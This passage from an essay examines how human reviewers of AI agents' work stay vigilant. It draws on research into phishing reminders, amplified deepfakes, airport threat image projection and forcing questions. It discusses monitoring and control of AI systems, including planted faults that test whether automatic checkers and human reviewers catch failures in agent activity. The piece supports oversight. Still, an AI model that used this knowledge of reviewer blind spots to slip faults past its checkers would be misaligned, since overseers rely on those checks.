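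Making faults more common would shorten the study. If half the outputs were faulty, 48 would be enough, and each condition would take 24 minutes. But Josephs and colleagues found that people became much more reluctant to flag fakes when fakes were rare, and vigilance research is about rare events. A rate of 20% would be a reasonable compromise for a first study. It would require 120 outputs, or an hour per condition, though a null result would leave open whether music helps when faults are rarer.

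Another option is to show each person only a few faults and combine the results, as Anthropic did with its testers. This keeps faults rare without exhausting anyone. The researchers would also have to record how often people refused safe commands, and they could estimate d′ only for whole groups.

The researchers should also record which outputs people opened and for how long, to help distinguish people who skipped checks from people who checked but were less able to spot faults. The planted faults should include some that people can notice at a glance, such as a misspelt name, and some that they have to work out, such as a refund that the code ignores. People should often be able to catch both kinds when they aren't distracted, unlike many of the silent defects in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues. If music improved detection of both kinds, the comparison with voice deepfakes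 would be stronger than it now appears. If it helped people find misspelt names but not ignored refunds, the benefit would be limited to faults that people notice at a glance.

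## Which added signals help a reviewer

Background music carries no information about the work under review, so at best it keeps the reviewer awake. Other signals relate to the review itself. A reminder can bring the goal of checking back to mind, a highlight can show where a fault may be, and a required question can make the reviewer do some of the checking. These might help even a busy reviewer, who has little use for extra stimulation. But they all take time, and some depend on software that can already find faults.

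### Reminders to check

A busy person may be able to recognise a fraud but not think to look for one. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Phishing detection in multitasking contexts*, using phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. In two online experiments, people judged emails while keeping other information in memory. According to Binghamton University's *Phishing emails and multitasking don’t mix, new study shows*, the 977 participants memorised numbers or details about work.

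People with more to remember judged the emails less accurately, and a brief reminder partly offset this. Parker (2025), in *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds*, gives an example of the wording: "Be cautious, some messages may be phishing attempts".

Lu and colleagues draw on memory-for-goals theory, which holds that people act on the goal most active in their memory, and that a goal fades while they attend to something else. People who are memorising numbers still know what a phishing email looks like, but they may forget to look for one. If the only problem were a lack of mental capacity, a reminder should hardly help, because it doesn't make the numbers easier to remember. The reminder did help, which suggests that a second task does harm partly by making people forget to check.

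The reminder helped more with emails that offered a gain, such as a gift card, than with emails that threatened a loss, such as a locked account. Parker attributes this to threats making people wary even without a reminder. But Jiang told Binghamton University that threatening messages are the hardest to detect "no matter what you do". The reminder is unnecessary for threats if people are already wary of them, but if people can't recognise the fraudulent ones, they need better help than a reminder.

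It is also unclear whether the reminder made people better at telling fraudulent emails from genuine ones or just more suspicious of all of them. The distracted reviewer in the invented example at the start caught five of ten faults and wrongly flagged nine of 90 sound outputs. If a reminder returned this reviewer's criterion to its undistracted level and left d′ unchanged, they would catch about seven faults but wrongly flag about 19 sound outputs, so their overall accuracy would fall from 86% to 78%. The same shift could raise accuracy in an experiment with a larger share of fraudulent emails.

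The researchers treated the memory task as people's main job and the emails as the secondary one. That setup is a good match for an approval prompt that appears while a programmer is writing to a colleague, but less so for a code review that the programmer has set aside time for.

Both universities recommend well-timed reminders, and Binghamton University suggests a coloured banner on suspicious messages. Such a banner would remind people to check, but it would also rely on software to decide which messages look suspicious, so evidence that a general warning helps doesn't show that the banner would.

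### Signals that point to the fault

Josephs and colleagues tested a signal that makes the fault itself easier to see. A model predicted which parts of a fake face had flaws that people would notice, then exaggerated the movement there until the face rippled and warped. The researchers altered every fake this way in advance and left the real clips unchanged. Separate groups of people then judged the clips under the same conditions as before.

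| Condition | Amplified fakes caught | Gain over ordinary fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.1% | 22 points |
| Counting digits | 92.6% | 25 points |
| Clips cut to two seconds | 94.4% | 29 points |
| Blurred video | 93.2% | 28 points |
| Only one clip in five fake | 94.9% | 40 points |

When the faces in fakes rippled, counting digits lowered the hit rate by 2.5 points, compared with about six for ordinary fakes. The rarity of fakes, which had done the most harm to the detection of ordinary ones, made almost no difference, because people notice a rippling face even when they expect every clip to be real. Counting digits still raised the share of rippling fakes that people missed by half, from 4.9% to 7.4%.

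People may also not accept a signal that is always right. In a second experiment, 298 people rated each clip, saw a model's verdict and could then change their rating. They saw the verdict either as a line of text or as the video processed by the amplifying model. The verdict was always correct, but the researchers presented it as an estimate. Even with the warped videos, people identified only 64.4% of the fakes.

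The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain this low figure. In the first, people learned the right answer after every clip, so they could soon work out that a warped face meant a fake. In the second, they got no feedback and had already committed to an answer. The researchers had also removed the easiest fakes.

Warped videos led people to change their ratings more often than text did. People who were more confident at the start changed their ratings less often (a partial correlation of −0.39), while their accuracy without help made no difference. That is a bad sign for code review, because the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were usually confident when they had missed a defect.

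A real detector would miss some fakes. The faces in those clips would look normal, and viewers who had come to rely on the warping might take that as proof that the clips were real. Suppose a detector marks 80% of fakes and distracted viewers catch 92.6% of those. If they still catch 67.4% of the unmarked fakes, as they did without any help, they catch 88% overall. But medical students in the prescribing experiment avoided only 22% of the dangerous drugs when the alerts were faulty. If viewers caught unmarked fakes at that rate, they would catch 78% overall, and a detector that marked fewer than about 64% of fakes would leave them worse off than having no detector.

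These rates come from very different tasks, so the threshold is only illustrative. Josephs and colleagues warn that people who get used to obvious distortions may become less sensitive to subtle flaws in unmarked fakes. A detector could also distort a real face by mistake. The experiments included no such errors, so they can't show how often people would wrongly reject a real clip.

The nearest equivalent for AI review is software that highlights suspicious lines of code or flags a problem in an agent's work, as part of the Sidekick system did. Such software should help most with faults that people recognise once they look in the right place. Something the agent left out is harder to highlight, because there is no line to mark.

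### Planted faults

Airport screeners, like people who review AI work, look for things that are rarely there. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people missed about 10% of common targets but 30% to 40% or more of rare ones. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the weapon, the software reveals that it was a test.

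Threat image projection makes threats seem more common to baggage screeners, gives them regular feedback and measures their performance. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), many airports require screeners who fall below a minimum score to retrain and pass a test before they can return to work.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which threat detection improved at airports that had adopted the system compared with airports that hadn't. But the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily tell which features of the system matter. Their own laboratory experiments provide more detail.

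In one of these, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a target, the students' hit rate on the ordinary displays rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. Most of the added targets were of one type, and the improvement for the other type was not significant. In another experiment, all the added targets were of one type, and students got no better at finding the other.

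Eye tracking suggests why. Students did not inspect more items before deciding that a display contained no target. Instead, they looked first at items that resembled the targets the researchers had planted most often. Planting sums that ignore refunds might therefore train programmers to check sums, but do nothing to help them notice a command that exposes a password. (Planted faults from one broad category might help with the whole category, but Becker and colleagues did not test this.)

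Planted targets can also make people flag more sound items. Becker and colleagues couldn't test this properly because their students hardly ever gave false alarms. A T is unmistakable once seen, whereas a possible bug in a program may be debatable. Chen and Howe (2016) used more ambiguous targets in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, blurred discs that stood for tumours. In their study, planted targets raised both hits and false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity.

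This was a demanding comparison, because the alternative was a system in which two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. It doesn't show that planted targets are useless to somebody who works alone. The researchers also had to plant about 71 images with targets for every 100 ordinary ones to raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In a similar experiment with letters, people took longer to decide that an image contained no target (22.8 seconds, compared with 13.5).

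An alternative is to present short bursts of frequent targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which bursts with feedback were the only remedy that improved detection of rare targets, but they also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen items.

A higher false alarm rate may be acceptable in AI review if reviewers miss faults mainly because they are reluctant to flag them. Whether planting faults is worth the time depends on how much damage a missed fault does. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 outputs a week, five of them faulty, and spends three minutes on each. Adding 20 planted faults, the same proportion as in the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, takes an extra hour a week. If this raises the hit rate by 5.7 percentage points, as in their fourth experiment,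 the reviewer catches 0.285 more real faults a week, or one for about every three and a half hours of extra work. That would not be worthwhile if a missed fault took 100 minutes to repair, but it would be if a missed fault could expose customers' data.

The planted faults also measure a reviewer's performance. With 20 faults a week, an observed hit rate of 70% has a standard error of about 10 points, so one week's score is a very rough estimate. After 13 weeks the standard error is under three points.

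Planting faults in AI work would be harder than inserting a picture of a gun in an X-ray, because the picture is harmless but a planted bug could end up in the finished program. The software would have to remove every planted fault after the review, including those the reviewer missed, and never let a planted command run.

The planted faults would also have to look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that 51 screeners rated 600 test images from their own airport, and that about a third of such images had visible artifacts or showed an implausible scene, like a gun lying on top of a small purse. The average hit rate at that airport was 88%, but screeners may have scored some of those hits by recognising that the images were tests. If one AI model wrote all the planted bugs, programmers might learn to recognise its style.

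Reviewers would need feedback on planted faults, because otherwise they might never learn they had missed one. Feedback on everything else could be counterproductive. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which feedback on every item made people more reluctant to report rare targets, since it kept confirming there was nothing to find. Programmers may get similar feedback informally whenever code they accepted without much thought turns out to work.

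AI companies have begun to test software with planted flaws. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, planted failures in records of real agent activity to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic checkers would miss. It proposes that companies also measure how many planted flaws get past the software and the human reviewers together. If the software passes 80% of flaws to a person and the person misses 30% of those, 44% get through, even though the person catches 70% of the flaws they receive.

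A good score on planted faults needs to be checked against real faults. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record which AI outputs a person reviewed, what defects were found later and how long it took to find them. If reviewers caught nearly all the planted faults but serious defects kept turning up in work they had approved, the planted faults would be too easy to catch or of the wrong kind.

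### Giving some of the work back

People can also get better at monitoring a machine after doing its job themselves for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, ran three 30-minute sessions of the flight simulation from the earlier complacency experiments, again with automation monitoring the engine gauges.

One group had to monitor the gauges by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. A second group had to do so only if they had been missing too many failures. The gauges stayed automated for everyone else.

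All the groups detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that could be assigned ten minutes of manual work detected significantly more failures afterward, when the automation had resumed the task. They were as busy as before, so lost capacity can't easily explain the improvement. Rest probably doesn't explain it either, because the manual period gave people more to do.

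They may have relearned what a fault looked like or stopped taking the automation for granted. In the 1993 experiments, people became complacent when the automation stayed constant but remained attentive when it kept changing. Any change might therefore have helped, but this experiment had no group whose work changed in some other way.

The remedy took ten minutes of a 90-minute session, and people had to do three jobs at once for those ten minutes. Restricting it to people who need it saves effort but requires knowing how many failures each person misses. Researchers running a simulation know when every failure occurs, but a software company would need planted faults or a good record of later defects.

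The equivalent for a programmer isn't obvious, but reviewing some changes without the agent's summary or any automatic checks would be a closer match than writing code without the agent. Monitoring gauges by hand uses the same skill as noticing that the automation has missed a fault. Writing a function without an agent may keep the programmer's knowledge fresh, but it uses a different skill from reviewing one.

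### Questions before acceptance

A cognitive forcing function makes a person think before they can proceed, for example by asking why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. Earlier research found that such questions could make people less likely to follow bad suggestions, but people tended to dislike the ones that worked best. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried cognitive forcing functions on the plans that AI systems draw up before starting a task.

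In an online experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. The researchers had put a mistake in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, including any mistake.

After reading both, people rated how ready the work was. One group then had to choose a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed. Another group had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then rated the work again and described any problems.

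People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, significantly fewer than people who answered the what-if question. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance. But they found no significant difference on this measure between people who answered that question and people who answered none, and that comparison matters most for somebody deciding whether to add a question.

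A more detailed analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. People who answered the question about assumptions had the highest raw accuracy of the four groups, but in this analysis their odds of describing the problems correctly were less than half those of people who answered no question (odds ratio 0.45).

The model's ranking of the groups is the reverse of the raw ranking. The model also makes the faulty plans look easier to judge than the sound ones, the opposite of what the raw scores show. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally treated wrong answers as right ones. In that case, the question about assumptions would have more than halved the odds of a wrong answer, which would be good evidence that it works. Without a reanalysis, the experiment is weak support for forced questions.

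The questions did not significantly change people's ratings of their overall workload. This is encouraging, though such ratings can be misleading, as they were in the prescribing experiment. People found answering both questions the most helpful, but it had no clear advantage over answering one, so their opinion of a prompt is evidently a poor guide to whether it works.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how a good question might help. The questions often sent people back to the source document, which some had barely looked at. One person had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking. When asked about assumptions, they noticed that the AI had relied on information that wasn't in the source.

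Nobody in the experiment had a second task. A busy reviewer might choose the first plausible answer and move on, particularly because any answer would be accepted. A question that the reviewer can only answer by checking, such as which files a command will delete, might work better.

### When prompts become interruptions

All these signals interrupt the person they are supposed to help. One interviewee said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process", and another found the question about assumptions "more annoying than helpful". A reminder in the middle of a difficult function could disrupt a programmer's memory just as a message would. This is a reason to put prompts at natural breaks, as Ghosh and colleagues did by asking their questions after people had read the draft.

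Repetition is a more serious problem. An approval prompt is itself a signal to stop and check, yet Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after they had seen dozens of prompts. A reminder that works in a short experiment could likewise go unnoticed after a month. The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues lasted about an hour and gave each person only five questions or pairs of questions, so it can't show whether people would still answer thoughtfully the hundredth time.

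A rough calculation shows why designers should use reminders sparingly. Suppose a new reminder leads to an extra check half the time, and each appearance makes it a tenth less effective. If it appears with all of 100 outputs, it leads to about five extra checks, mostly near the beginning. If ten of the outputs are faulty, those checks will cover half a faulty output on average. If the reminder instead appears only with the ten riskiest outputs, five of which are faulty, it leads to just over three extra checks, but they cover 1.6 faulty outputs on average.

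Binghamton University likewise advises companies not to overwhelm staff with reminders about every message. But selective reminders depend on software to judge the risk, so people may start to assume that a message without one is safe, as they might with a face that doesn't warp.

Planted faults are less likely to lose their effect as reviewers get used to them, because a convincing one looks like ordinary work until the reviewer has responded to it. A company could also use them to check whether a reminder still works, by showing it to half its reviewers, chosen at random, and comparing how many planted faults the two groups catch each week. If the difference disappeared after a month, the company could drop the reminder and spare its reviewers the interruption.
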